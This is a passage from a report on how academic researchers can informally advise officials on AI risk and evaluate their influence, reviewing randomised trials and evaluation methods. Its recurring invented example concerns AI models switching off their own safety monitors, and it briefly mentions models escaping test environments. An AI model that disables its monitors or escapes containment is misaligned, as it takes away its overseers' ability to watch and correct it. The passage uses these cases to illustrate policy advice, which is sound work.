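A researcher needs only one sentence in her first email to declare her interests, such as "I work at the University of Leeds, and my research on this has funding from Google." She can give the full declaration at the start of the first meeting, before she offers any advice. If she waits until the end, the official has to reconsider everything he has just heard, and may wonder why she waited.

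She should also declare her interests in two or three lines at the top of any memo or draft comments, since officials forward documents to colleagues who weren't in the meeting. When a new subject comes up months later, she can repeat the interests relevant to it, because an official who remembers that she once worked with a chip company may not connect this with a question about export controls.

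When any of a researcher's interests change, she should send the official a short message before giving more advice. A job offer is the most awkward case. If an AI company is recruiting her while she comments on rules that would apply to it, she should tell the official, suggest someone else to comment on those rules, and stop commenting on them herself until she has turned the job down.

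## What informal contact has been shown to achieve

A researcher can win officials' trust and still have no effect on what they decide. Randomised experiments are the best way to test whether contact with researchers changes decisions, because they compare officials who heard from researchers with similar officials who didn't. The three most useful experiments concerned child and family policy in the US Congress, Covid-19 in American state legislatures, and tax collection in Brazil. For AI risk, this report has only individual cases, which rely on journalism and on what participants say about their own influence.

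### The trial in Congress

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, Penn State's matching scheme, is unusual in that its own team has tested it. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial in the Congress that sat in 2019 and 2020. The team randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to either the scheme or a comparison group. Comparison offices received publicly available research materials, and comparison researchers received a standard training course on working with policymakers.

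A member of the scheme's staff first met a congressional aide to ask what the office wanted to do about children and families, and what evidence it needed. Staff then searched the scheme's network for researchers with the right expertise and offered them training, including on how to avoid lobbying. The aide met a small team of researchers, with someone from the scheme guiding the discussion. Afterwards they agreed on the next steps and who would take them. An office might ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness for a hearing or comments on the wording of a bill.

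The meetings often didn't go as planned. For *Improving the influence of evidence in policy creation* (Guillot-Wright and Oliver, 2022), one of the study's two researchers moved to the Washington area, watched 24 meetings and joined the dinners afterwards. Some aides found the number of researchers in the room "overwhelming". Aides forgot meetings or cancelled at the last minute, and one researcher missed hers because of a fire on the metro. Another found that people mostly didn't want to discuss what she had prepared. According to a member of the scheme's staff, most researchers never watched the recorded training.

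Matching began in April 2019, and Crowley and colleagues examined the 2,029 bills and resolutions that the offices introduced over the next six months. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those (about 27%) contained language about research. The scheme did not lead offices to introduce more child and family bills, but 23.3% more offices in the scheme than in the comparison group introduced at least one with research language. The two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial.

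Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence* slightly misstates this result when it says that legislators in the scheme introduced "23% more bills" referring to research. The trial counted offices that introduced at least one such bill, so an office that introduced ten counted once.

It is also unclear whether the 23.3% is a gap in percentage points or a relative increase. The accepted manuscript gives no confidence interval for it. The table shows a rough calculation for each reading. Both calculations assume that the analysis covered 92 offices, which fits the manuscript's percentages, and that the offices were split evenly between the groups.

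| Meaning of "23.3% more" | Offices in the scheme | Comparison offices | Difference (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.3 percentage points | 77% | 54% | 23 points (4 to 42) |
| A relative increase of 23.3% | 72% | 58% | 14 points (−6 to 33) |

In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology), Crowley and Scott call the difference statistically significant. That fits the first reading better, since the second interval includes zero. On either reading, the result depends on between six and eleven offices. The scheme's effect may have been large or very small.

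The trial also included a staff survey. Staff in the scheme rated research 7% higher than the comparison group did as a way of understanding problems (conceptual use). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued research for making specific decisions or for defending a position.

The 7% gap is weak evidence. Its p-value was 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4 times in 100 if the scheme had no effect. But Crowley and colleagues compared three kinds of use, and three independent comparisons would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one result below the usual 5% threshold by luck. Staff who had just received free help may also have felt obliged to say research was valuable. Guillot-Wright and Oliver, who also co-authored the trial paper, interviewed 17 policymakers and concluded that staff attitudes to evidence had not changed overall.

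Researchers in the scheme also came to know more about the lobbying rules and were more likely to think that policy work improved their own research. Their contact with policymakers held roughly steady, while the comparison group's fell. A smaller version of the scheme in Texas trained researchers to work with state legislators. In *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, participants' average rating of their own knowledge of how to support a legislator's office rose from 3.18 to 4.20 out of 5. The training made them more confident, but these ratings don't show whether legislators got better help.

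This help takes fairly little money and time. Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, put the cost of the scheme at about $1,600 per congressional office. In an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, and some 30 researchers spent about 288 hours answering them, an average of less than four hours per request. An academic with limited time could manage that occasionally.

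### Research terms and better policy

Coders counted a bill as using research if it referred to scientific evidence, reported statistical results, cited peer-reviewed work or called for a study. By this definition, a bill that only told an agency to study how chatbots affect children would count, but a bill that banned a dangerous AI practice on researchers' advice would not count if it didn't mention research. The definition also didn't consider whether the research was good or whether the bill interpreted it correctly.

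The coders also did not judge whether the bills would have helped any children. Introducing a bill is an early step, and most bills never become law.

Crowley and Scott point out that bills that refer to research do better. In a review of 30 years of federal bills on behavioural health, those that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. Juvenile justice bills that named a type of study, such as a randomised trial, were 65% more likely to get out of committee. But experienced legislators with good staff probably cite more research and also pass more bills, so the citations may not be the cause. If citations do help bills pass, they could also help bad bills pass.

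The measure is still better than counting clicks on an email, because someone in the office had to add words to a draft law. It suggests that staff acted on what they heard, but it doesn't show whether what they did was sensible.

### Emails to state legislators

Matching people one by one takes a lot of work, so the Penn State team also built a less laborious model called SCOPE, which emails researchers' fact sheets to many legislators at once. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (2023), Scott, Collier and colleagues tested it on 4,050 state legislators on health committees, randomly choosing 3,034 to receive the emails and 1,016 to receive nothing. The second group was smaller because the team thought it wrong, in a pandemic, to withhold information from more legislators than the statistical analysis required.

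For about a year from spring 2020, legislators in the first group and their staff received up to 75 emails. Each email, sent in a researcher's name, explained why its subject was timely, linked to a fact sheet of a page or two, and included an offer to answer questions. Some fact sheets covered public health measures such as masks, and others covered problems the pandemic had affected, such as drug use and violence.

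Each mailing led to an average of two meaningful exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. Seventy-five mailings would have produced about 150 exchanges among more than 3,000 offices. Most of the legislators probably never spoke to a researcher, so SCOPE was mainly a test of regular emails.

To measure the effect, the team searched the legislators' own social media posts about Covid-19 for around 200 research phrases, such as "data shows" and "evidence-based". Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more posts containing these phrases (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%). Scott and colleagues estimate this amounted to 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators over 16 months. Seventy per cent of all the legislators wrote no such posts.

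Most of the increase came from phrases the team classed as conceptual, which refer to ideas such as risk factors and disparities. Before statistical adjustment, the average legislator in the email group wrote 0.23 more research posts than one in the comparison group, and conceptual phrases accounted for 0.21 of that. Some legislators may have begun to think about the pandemic differently, but the fact sheets used these terms too, so others may simply have picked up the vocabulary.

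The email group also wrote 69% fewer posts about producing or sharing new research. (The abstract reports a 31% fall, apparently a misreading of a ratio of 0.31.) Perhaps these legislators felt they already had enough evidence to act on. If so, this lowered their score for research use, because asking for another study counts as using research, as it also did in the Congress trial.

Scott and colleagues did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator's post claiming that "data shows" masks are useless would have counted toward the total. The trial does show, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, that a year of short emails can affect how some politicians talk in public.

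### What Brazilian mayors did with research

A study of local government in Brazil came closer to measuring decisions. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities whose 2016 convention brought 1,818 mayors in their sample to the capital. They invited a random 881 of these mayors to a 45-minute session about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the letters and the findings of earlier trials, and each mayor received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the team asked local officials, usually in the finance department, whether their municipality sent such letters.

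In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities did. Attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points. But only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised it by about 4 points on average, or one extra municipality for about every 26 invitations.

The study by Hjort and colleagues is the best evidence in this section that officials act on research once they learn about it. It doesn't show how much the meeting itself mattered, because it compared invited mayors with uninvited ones and had no third group that received only the printed summary. The mayors who attended also knew that an organisation they trusted was hosting the session, which may have influenced them.

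The research findings may not have been essential either. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors might have adopted the letters just from learning about them, or because the session reminded them that unpaid taxes were a problem. In either case, a recommendation without the findings might have worked as well. But a third of the comparison group already used the letters, so they were already fairly well known. A reminder about unpaid taxes might also have led mayors to adopt other tax policies, yet the session did not increase the use of another common one, financial incentives for paying.

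A second experiment involved no personal contact, so it offers a clue about what such contact adds. In it, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, used a tablet to estimate privately how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores in their own municipality. They could then give up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to see the result of a real study. On average, they offered tickets worth about $36, under the team's assumptions. Once they saw a result, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, although roughly a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

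They also gave more weight to larger studies, though less than a statistician would. A Colombian study had almost 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but they gave its result only about 1.8 times the weight.

Seeing a number on a screen can change a politician's mind, at least for a few minutes. This suggests that much of the value of a meeting may lie in getting a busy person to look at the evidence, though proving this would take an experiment that compares meetings with memos.

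Reminder letters were an easy case because they are cheap and simple, and they bring in money for the government that sends them. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether research would have the same effect on a harder and more expensive policy. In another experiment, cited by Scott and colleagues, legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it. Supporting a bill is a more political decision than sending a letter, but the legislators were still deciding on a specific proposal already in front of them.

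### Relationships and slower changes of mind

All these experiments measured outcomes within about two years, and the Congress trial followed offices for only six months. Changes in how officials understand a problem may take longer and may not appear in the text that researchers code. Interviews are better for studying these changes, although people can easily misremember where an idea came from.

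In interviews from the Congress trial, Guillot-Wright and Oliver found no long-term relationships between researchers and congressional staff. Staff instead got to know the scheme's organisers, who arranged the meetings, answered the emails and passed on the briefs. Researchers often did not know what happened next, and one wondered whether the work "just sort of disappears into the ether of the Hill".

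Yet both staff and researchers said the single conversations were useful. An aide may find it easier to call one person for evidence than to keep up with a hundred academics. Guillot-Wright and Oliver leave open whether long professional friendships do more to promote the use of evidence than a well-timed conversation with a stranger.

That seems to conflict with the health policy interviews described earlier, in which trust grew through repeated contact. The people in those studies had mostly worked with researchers on projects, which gave them a reason to keep talking, while participants in the congressional scheme had a few meetings at most. The health interviews also couldn't include relationships that never started.

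Some experimental evidence from outside national politics supports contact over several years. Crowley and Scott describe a programme that brought researchers together with more than 400 community leaders, including people from schools and the police, to reduce drug use among young people. The team followed them for about five years. Participants became twice as likely as a comparison group to recognise a programme backed by evidence, and nearly three times as likely to understand how to run one properly. But this was structured work on a shared local problem, which is very different from occasional informal conversations with a civil servant.

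Timing may matter as much as closeness. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of research on congressional offices written for animal advocates, reports that staff look for supporting science once their office has a position. When the office has no position, they could learn more, but they often lack the time, contacts and readily usable material. A researcher who wants to change how staff think should therefore try to meet them while the office's position is still forming, and give them something short.

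Some politicians would like to hear from academics more often. "It would be great if academics contacted us more," a participant says in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, which is based on interviews about health policy. This person wanted evidence to drive ideas for bills "instead of lobbyists". The participants saw informal contact as helpful but not sufficient, and all of them thought the most effective and feasible solution was to set up and expand independent research agencies.

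### Tracing advice on AI

The AI email experiment with state legislators recorded clicks and webinar sign-ups, so it can't show whether anyone used the material. To learn whether advice influenced decisions, we have to start with a published decision and trace it back to the advice. Three cases mentioned earlier show how much of that process is publicly documented.

The oldest example is the UK government's creation of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Researchers at Cambridge's centre for existential risk advised on AI, and they are the source of the claim that their advice helped bring the new body about. They know whom they talked to, but are less likely to know who else the officials were hearing from. British universities also earn money by demonstrating influence, which gives them a reason to describe it generously. The claim may still be true, but an outsider can confirm only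 that the government created the body, not that the researchers' advice contributed to the decision.

The American case is better documented. Jeff Alstott's email about sharing a licensing proposal with congressional staff is evidence of private contact, and the text of President Biden's executive order records the decision. Journalists have linked RAND, where Alstott worked, to the order's reporting requirements for AI developers.

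The reporting supports the claim that people at RAND contributed to part of the order, but not that Alstott's email led to it. He had lobbied a different branch of government for a licence, a much stricter policy than the order's duty to report. Nor does the reporting establish what the order would have contained without RAND's contribution. Company commitments, other advisers and officials' own ideas could all have led to something similar. The order was also short-lived, and even a researcher who writes a rule may change very little if the next president removes it.

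The third case, from Britain, has the clearest link between advice and a published document, because the two are nearly the same text. ControlAI drafted a bill on superintelligence, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Such bills very rarely become law. A bill like this could count as a success in the Congress trial, which counted bills at introduction, if it mentioned research, but it would so far be a failure in the Brazilian study, which measured what governments were actually doing. The drafters were also campaigners, so the case is weak evidence of what an academic can achieve by answering questions.

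In these cases, the evidence linking informal contact to a decision tends to be weaker when the decision is more important. The clearest link is to a bill with little chance of passing, while the link to the most consequential decision depends on reporting about private conversations. The link to a philanthropic funder, which can't pass laws, is better documented than the links to the British or American government decisions because the funder's announcement cites a forecasting tournament.

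The effect of informal contact is harder to trace in bigger decisions because more people contribute to them. Many advisers could say they had suggested something like the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, before Britain set it up in 2023, and several might be right. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a poor test of informal contact for a different reason. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including academics, to lead the drafting, so their influence, which may have been considerable, came through a formal role.

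### How far the results carry over to AI risk

The experiments in Congress, the state legislatures and Brazil did not concern AI, and none of them tested contact with civil servants, who are often the most sensible people for a researcher to approach. Applying the results to an official who is writing rules for AI companies therefore means extrapolating to both a different topic and a different audience.

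The biggest difference between these cases and AI risk is probably the state of the evidence. The congressional scheme is meant to give offices the view of a whole field instead of one person's favourite study, which is feasible for many questions about child welfare. For AI catastrophe, somebody first has to decide who speaks for the field. An office matched with three researchers who expect a disaster would learn something very different from an office matched with three sceptics, and both might then write bills that use many research terms. The mayors heard about a policy that several trials had tested, but no such trials show that licensing AI models prevents a catastrophe.

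The results should apply better to narrow technical questions, such as why a model's score on a safety test may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. Researchers who disagree about extinction risk can often agree on the answers to such questions, and an aide can put those answers straight into a draft.

Industry could make informal contact less or more effective on AI than on child maltreatment. AI companies employ lobbyists who can answer a researcher's brief the next morning, while few companies stand to lose billions of dollars from a bill about child maltreatment. Scott and colleagues, who developed the congressional scheme, say that profitable industries drive much of policy. But an aide who hears mostly from companies has more to gain from an independent opinion, as the California legislator suggested. Many congressional staff also knew very little about AI when they first met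 campaigners, so they had more to learn from a good conversation.

Political attention makes it harder to change minds because more offices already have a position and want evidence to support it. The SCOPE trial is mildly encouraging because its emails had a measurable effect on what legislators wrote, even though Covid-19 was a highly prominent and divisive subject. However, Scott, Collier and colleagues warn against generalising from the pandemic to other topics, and they measured vocabulary, which is easier to change than a vote.

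Researchers may also end up talking mostly to one party. *Insight for knowledge brokers*, a study of congressional staff whom the matching scheme contacted in 2021 and 2022, found that Democratic and mid-level staff were more likely to agree to a meeting. The parties have started to divide on AI, so if the same happened there, a scheme open to everyone could still come to look partisan. It would need extra effort to reach Republican offices, and the average effect from the child policy trial wouldn't show how well that effort worked.

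AI also changes faster than most of the subjects these schemes cover. An aide who had a good briefing in April 2026 on whether models could escape a test environment would have needed another after the break-in at Hugging Face that July. One conversation may be enough to explain a stable body of research on child maltreatment, but a briefing on AI probably goes out of date within months. This is a reason to value repeated contact more than the Congress trial alone would suggest.

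Some policy staff will probably meet AI researchers, find the conversation useful and occasionally use it in a draft. But a difference of six to eleven offices on child and family bills is too weak a basis for predicting how many AI bills would change, let alone whether they would make anyone safer. Repeating the matching on AI for 48 offices, half the number in the original trial, would cost about $77,000 at the scheme's rate of $1,600 each, excluding evaluation.

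## Evaluating whether the contact made a difference

The trial in Congress estimated the average effect of a matching scheme across about a hundred offices. A researcher who phones one official in March and sees new guidance in June has no comparison group. She has to judge from incomplete evidence whether the guidance would have been the same without her. Research on how to do this mostly concerns health policy and British universities. For AI, the main sources are organisations' reports on their own work, which they write partly for donors.

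### Why private influence is hard to prove

The civil servant who asked whether AI models switch off their own monitoring may end up advising companies, in his guidance, to run the monitor where the model can't reach it. This idea is fairly obvious, so a colleague, a think tank and an AI company may have suggested it as well as the researcher, even if she feels that she changed the policy.

A researcher can ask the official whether her advice made a difference, but his answer is limited evidence. He may have forgotten who said what. He may give her too much credit because she was helpful and praise is easy to give, or too little because he thinks the idea was his own. The early drafts that could settle the question are often confidential, as are the other advisers' emails.

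Effects can also take years. Tunn, Alderdice and Knight (2025), in *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, followed 110 articles from an Oxford-led, government-funded unit that studies maternal and newborn care. Citations in policy documents and clinical guidelines typically appeared 183 weeks, or about three and a half years, after an article was published. By then the official who first heard about the research may well have changed jobs. Tunn and colleagues recommend asking policymakers how they are using research at the time, because memories fade.

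Researchers are often unsure whether their contact with policymakers made a difference. In interviews for *University-Based Researchers as Knowledge Brokers for Climate Policies and Action*, seven climate researchers called their work with policymakers "very effective", while 21 rated it lower. They might have given higher ratings in an application for promotion.

### How few schemes have an evaluation

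Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, tried to list all British schemes for bringing researchers and officials together, along with prominent examples from abroad. They found 513 organisations running 1,923 activities, including training courses, fellowships, networking events and policy briefs. About 6% of these activities had public evaluations that they could find.

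That figure is 141 out of 2,321, a larger total because some activities count under more than one heading. Oliver and colleagues also give a range of 3 to 13%, based on the 57 evaluations they found. The lower end is 57 out of 2,321. The upper end should apparently be 11%, since they describe it as 57 out of 513 organisations. *What works to promote academic-policy engagement?* (2022), the same team's summary on the British government's Government Science and Engineering blog, uses the 3% figure. The exact share is uncertain, but on any of these counts the great majority of activities had no public evaluation.

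The evaluations that did exist were often weak. Many were end-of-project summaries, often written by people who had worked on the original project. None convincingly showed that an activity had led decision-makers to use more evidence. The search ended in December 2020, before the trial in Congress was published, and it could not find evaluations that organisations kept private. But *What works when it comes to policy engagement*, from the Universities Policy Engagement Network (UPEN), accepts the general criticism and says nobody has collected the data systematically.

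According to Government Science and Engineering, almost none of the activities had a goal clear enough to test. An organiser who wants "impact" or a researcher who only hopes to be useful can count almost anything as success afterwards.

### Deciding what would count as success

A theory of change sets out the steps by which an activity should lead to its goal. In a fellowship that places academics in government, the academics might first learn how officials work and make lasting contacts. Better use of research might follow much later. Informal contact has similar steps, each with its own evidence and its own reason why that evidence might appear even if the contact made no difference.

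| Step | What the researcher might see | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | The official asks for a second call | He is being polite |
| Understanding | He explains the problem correctly to a colleague | He read about it elsewhere |
| Use | The draft guidance changes | Other advisers asked for the same change |
| Decision | The department publishes the guidance with the change | The minister already wanted it |
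| Outcome | Fewer AI models switch off their monitors | Companies fixed the problem to please customers |

Before she starts, the researcher should choose a step for the team to take and a date to check whether it happened. "By June, the team will have discussed where companies should run the monitor" is a modest goal, but she can find out whether it was met. It is also a fairer test of a half-hour call than whether AI became safer.

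If nothing changes after the contact, the researcher may not be at fault. *The development of ORACLe* (Makkar, Turner and colleagues, 2016) describes a framework from Australian health policy in which officials' use of research depends on whether their organisation can support it. An office may have no access to journals, no training and a boss who isn't interested in evidence. A researcher who notices this can offer the office summaries, or try a different team.

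### A dated log

The cheapest method is to write a few lines after every contact. An entry, invented here, might read:

> On 12 March I had a 30-minute video call with two officials from the guidance team. They asked whether a model can switch off its monitor. I said one did so in about one test in eight, and suggested running the monitor where the model can't reach it. I don't know who else has suggested this. They'll circulate a draft in May, and I think there's a 20% chance that it changes because of this call.

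The entry records what she said and when, before she knows how things turn out. If a February draft already included the rule, she will know the rule didn't come from her call. The entry also records who asked the question, which helps because an official's request is better evidence of interest than an email she sent him.

A log of contacts can't show that they changed anything, and it is easy to inflate. Someone can split one conversation into three entries or leave out the people who never replied. Universities may encourage such inflation. In a survey reported in *Researcher engagement in policy deemed societally beneficial yet unrewarded*, researchers said that institutions judged policy engagement mostly by the number and prominence of activities. Only 30% of established researchers said their institution considered outcomes. A log is more reliable if it records every approach, including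 the failures, and separates officials' requests from the researcher's own offers.

Information laws may cover a researcher's log of her contacts with officials, so she should identify them only by job title where she can. If an official told her something in confidence, she can note that they discussed the subject without writing down what he said.

### Policy citations and what they miss

A policy citation is a reference from a government, parliamentary or think-tank document to a piece of research. Overton, a commercial database, collects these documents from the web and matches their references to published research, so a researcher can search for citations of her own articles in a few minutes.

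Few policy documents cite any research. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 17.5 million documents in Overton and found at least one scholarly reference in 7.7% of them, including 4.7% of government documents and 31.0% of think-tank documents. Officials may read research without citing it, as Murat and colleagues acknowledge, so 4.7% is not the share of government decisions that draw on research. A researcher who wants citations is therefore more likely to get them by approaching think tanks, even if talking to a civil servant would be a better use of her time.

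The coverage is also uneven. English accounts for 67.1% of the documents and the United States for 40%. The software works best on Western referencing styles and may miss local research cited in Japanese or Chinese. Overton's *Using policy related metrics responsibly in research assessment* adds that some documents never appear online, that the software sometimes matches a reference to the wrong article, and that it can treat one author as two people if her middle initial is used inconsistently.

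Overton can generally match a reference to research only if the work has a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles. Much writing on AI risk appears in blog posts and web reports that don't have one. The United Nations University's *Tracking research policy impact* suggests also searching the text of policy documents for an institute's name. This finds more, but a passing mention of an institute is weaker evidence than a reference to a particular study.

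Tunn and colleagues show how much checking a citation count needs. Their search for the 110 articles on maternity and newborn care returned 188 documents in Overton. They read each one and removed duplicates, translations and errors, which left 115. Fourteen of the discarded documents had listed an article only as evidence their writers had excluded. A second database, Altmetric, brought the total to 134. These documents cited 43 of the articles, and the other 67 had no citations.

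The search also missed a real success. NHS England, which runs England's health service, had asked the unit to study the check-up that new mothers should receive six weeks after giving birth. The researchers found that some women were less likely than others to get one, and told NHS England in an unpublished report. The report led to a 2019 meeting at which NHS England and the British Medical Association agreed to make the check an essential service in family doctors' contracts, with an extra £12 million to pay for it. The requirement took effect in 2020. The journal article appeared in September 2021, and by March 2025 no policy document in either database had cited it.

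Although NHS England had formally commissioned the work, this case is especially relevant to informal contact because a private report and a meeting changed what doctors had to do, yet the databases recorded nothing. The researchers plan to make future reports and briefs easier to cite by giving them DOIs, which isn't possible for phone calls.

A policy citation can also mean very little. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) points out that some policy documents, such as the assessments of the UN's climate panel, exist mainly to review research. They therefore cite a great many papers. The International AI Safety Report is similar, so a citation there shows that its writers found a paper relevant, but it is weak evidence that any government acted on it.

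A researcher can raise her count of policy citations by citing her own paper in written evidence to a parliamentary committee, which may be classed as a policy document. A think tank can raise its count by citing its earlier reports. Tunn and colleagues found 671 policy citations of the documents that had cited their unit's articles, and 197 of these came from the same organisation as the document they cited. Anyone using these counts should read the sentence around each citation and exclude citations written by the researcher or her colleagues.

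### Testimonials and impact case studies

A testimonial is an official's statement about what a researcher contributed. It can include details that no database contains, such as that the official rewrote a paragraph after a call with her. But officials have little reason to refuse a request for praise, and the researcher chooses whom to ask, often the person who liked her most. She may even draft the letter for him to sign.

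A short conversation with the policy official soon after the decision can help a researcher judge whether her advice made a difference. She can ask what he would have written if they had never spoken, who else had suggested the change, and which parts of her advice he ignored. She should ask these questions before telling him what influence she hopes to claim. An evaluator he doesn't know may get franker answers, since he can criticise her without being rude to her face.

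British universities include testimonials in impact case studies for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of their research. The REF counts effects, changes and benefits outside academia, including those on public policy. A case study describes the research and its effects, and lists sources that support the claim. It is more useful than a testimonial letter alone because readers can look up the documents and organisations it names. However, tracing influence this way takes a lot of work, according to an LSE (2022) article.

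Universities choose their most impressive case studies, so the collection can't show how often advice succeeds. Each case study is also based on the university's own research. A researcher who spent a year explaining other people's work to officials therefore has less to submit than one whose article the officials cited, though she may have helped them more.

*How does Arts and Humanities research influence public policymaking?* (Holmes-Henderson and Sewell, 2024) collects 21 accounts that resemble REF case studies. Holmes-Henderson and Sewell gathered them through an online form and say they hoped to help readers find "good news stories". One account is about Holmes-Henderson herself. She worked with the curriculum team at England's Department for Education for a year, and on her last day the education secretary announced £4 million for teaching Latin.

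This striking coincidence is weak evidence, because a department must plan a £4 million programme well before announcing it. Two other facts in her account are more persuasive. The programme was for schools outside London and the South East, where her research had found that pupils had less access to classics, and the department later paid her to write two reports. Even so, the department already wanted more pupils to study languages, and we can't tell from her account what it would have done without her.

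### Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, is a more careful way to test such a story. The evaluator writes down each step by which the contact could have led to the change, collects evidence for each step, and lists other explanations. She then looks for more evidence wherever the account is weakest. The result is a "contribution claim" that the contact was one real cause among several.

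For the monitoring guidance, the steps might be that the officials understood the suggestion, discussed it with colleagues, put it in the draft and kept it there when companies objected. The researcher may have good evidence that they understood it and put it in the draft, but none that they discussed it. She could then ask whether the team met between her call and the draft. If they met and nobody mentioned her suggestion, her explanation becomes doubtful.

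The method can show that a researcher's claim of influence is plausible and which part of it is doubtful, but it can't measure how much credit she deserves. It is also easy to abuse, because once she knows the outcome, she can nearly always write a believable account of how her contact led to it. She can also choose weak alternative explanations that are easy to rule out. To guard against this, she should write down the steps she expects before the decision is made and name a fact that would prove her wrong. Someone else who advised the same team could then suggest the alternatives, since that person has an incentive to suggest strong ones.

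### A worked example of process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher examines a single event closely and judges how well each piece of evidence fits the rival explanations. In the version used here, she also puts numbers on those judgements. The numbers in this example are invented.

She wants to know whether the May draft would have lacked the rule about monitors if the March meeting had never happened. She starts with the 20% chance from her log that the meeting made this difference. Dividing that by the 80% chance that it didn't gives starting odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25.

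The draft then arrives, and it uses a distinctive phrase of hers. She thinks this would happen 60% of the time if the meeting mattered and 10% of the time if it didn't. The phrase is six times as likely if the meeting mattered, so she multiplies her odds that it did by 6.

Next, an official tells her that others had proposed the same change. She thinks there is a 40% chance he would say this if the meeting mattered and an 80% chance if it didn't. His comment is half as likely if the meeting mattered, so she multiplies her odds that it did by 0.5. She then divides the new odds by one plus the new odds to get a probability.

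| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the meeting changed the draft |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20% |
| Her wording appears | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60% |
| Others had proposed the change | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = about 43% |

She should now be more confident than she was in March that the contact made a difference, but it is still more likely than not that the draft would have included the rule anyway. The borrowed phrase may show only that the official liked her wording.

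Multiplying assumes that the two clues are independent once we know whether the meeting mattered. That is, whether or not the meeting mattered, seeing her phrase in the draft should not change the chance that the official mentions other proposals. This may well be false. If the meeting didn't matter, her phrase probably reached the draft through another adviser who had read her work, and the official would then almost certainly mention that adviser. If the 80% should be 100%, the second multiplier falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the odds become 0.6, and the probability is about 38%.

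A less honest researcher could exploit the same weakness by counting one clue several times. Suppose her phrase also appears in the guidance's summary and in the press release. If she counts all three as separate clues, the odds become 0.25 × 6 × 6 × 6, or 54, and the probability rises above 98%. But the people who wrote the summary and the press release copied the phrase from the draft, so she has only one clue.

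The result also depends on her guesses. If she had started at 10% instead of 20%, the same two clues would bring her to 25%, and if she had started at 40%, they would bring her to 67%. If she had already published the phrase, other advisers could easily have used it, and she might decide that its appearance was only twice as likely if the meeting mattered as if it didn't. The two clues would then cancel out and leave her at 20%.

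The calculation is still useful because critics can see which guesses to dispute. It is more trustworthy if the researcher writes down her guesses before the draft arrives, or has a colleague with nothing to gain make them. Some evidence needs no calculation. For example, if a draft dated before the meeting already contains the rule, the rule can't have come from the meeting.

### Trials and staggered starts

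A single researcher has too few contacts for an experiment, but a fellowship or a matching scheme may have enough. The organisers can draw lots to decide which offices take part, as the teams in Congress and Brazil did. If officials object to being left out, the organisers can help every office and draw lots for the order.

Suppose organisers plan to brief 40 policy teams on AI, with ten starting immediately and ten more every three months. After four months, they can compare the 20 teams that have started with the 20 still waiting. A major AI incident in that time would affect both groups, so the organisers wouldn't mistake its effect for that of the briefings, as they could if they only compared the same teams before and after a briefing.

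A staggered start is less useful for measuring slow effects, because all 40 teams will have started by the end of nine months, leaving no comparison group. Officials also talk to each other. If a briefed team forwards the slides to a team that is still waiting, the difference between the two shrinks and the scheme looks less effective than it is.

Forty teams may also be too few. If 50% of the teams that have started changed a draft, against 30% of those waiting, that would be an excellent result. But with 20 teams in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly minus 10 to plus 50 percentage points, so the organisers couldn't rule out that the scheme had no effect.

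They also have to decide what to measure. Makkar and colleagues describe three measures built for SPIRIT, an Australian trial of a programme to increase the use of research in health policy. The first, ORACLe, is a 23-question interview in which a senior manager describes how the organisation supports the use of research. In the second, officials report their own use of research. The third measures how they used research in particular policy documents. Combining the three makes sense because an office might buy journal subscriptions that its staff don't use, or officials might exaggerate how much they read.

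ORACLe weights seven areas of support based on the choices of 24 experts, who put the most weight on training for leaders, training for staff, and resources such as access to research databases. Relationships with researchers were not among the top three. This is only expert opinion, but it suggests that informal contact may matter less than whether officials have the skills and tools to use research.

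Trials are harder to manipulate than anecdotes, but organisers can still measure ten outcomes and publish only the one that improved. If the measure is research language in bills, staff may just teach offices to add it. The organisers should publish their main measure before the trial starts, and someone outside the scheme should score the documents without knowing which offices took part.

### How two organisations report their influence

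The Forecasting Research Institute, which keeps much of its influence confidential, has mainly shown its case studies to its funders and let them judge how valuable the work was. It also sets targets for increasing prominent citations of its research.

Funders can ask harder questions than the public can, and they could phone an official to check a claim. But they have already backed the institute, so they may be slow to conclude that doing so was a mistake. The citation target is easier for others to check, as long as the institute defines "prominent". But it may also lead the institute to favour striking numbers, which journalists and report-writers will quote, over duller forecasts that one official needs.

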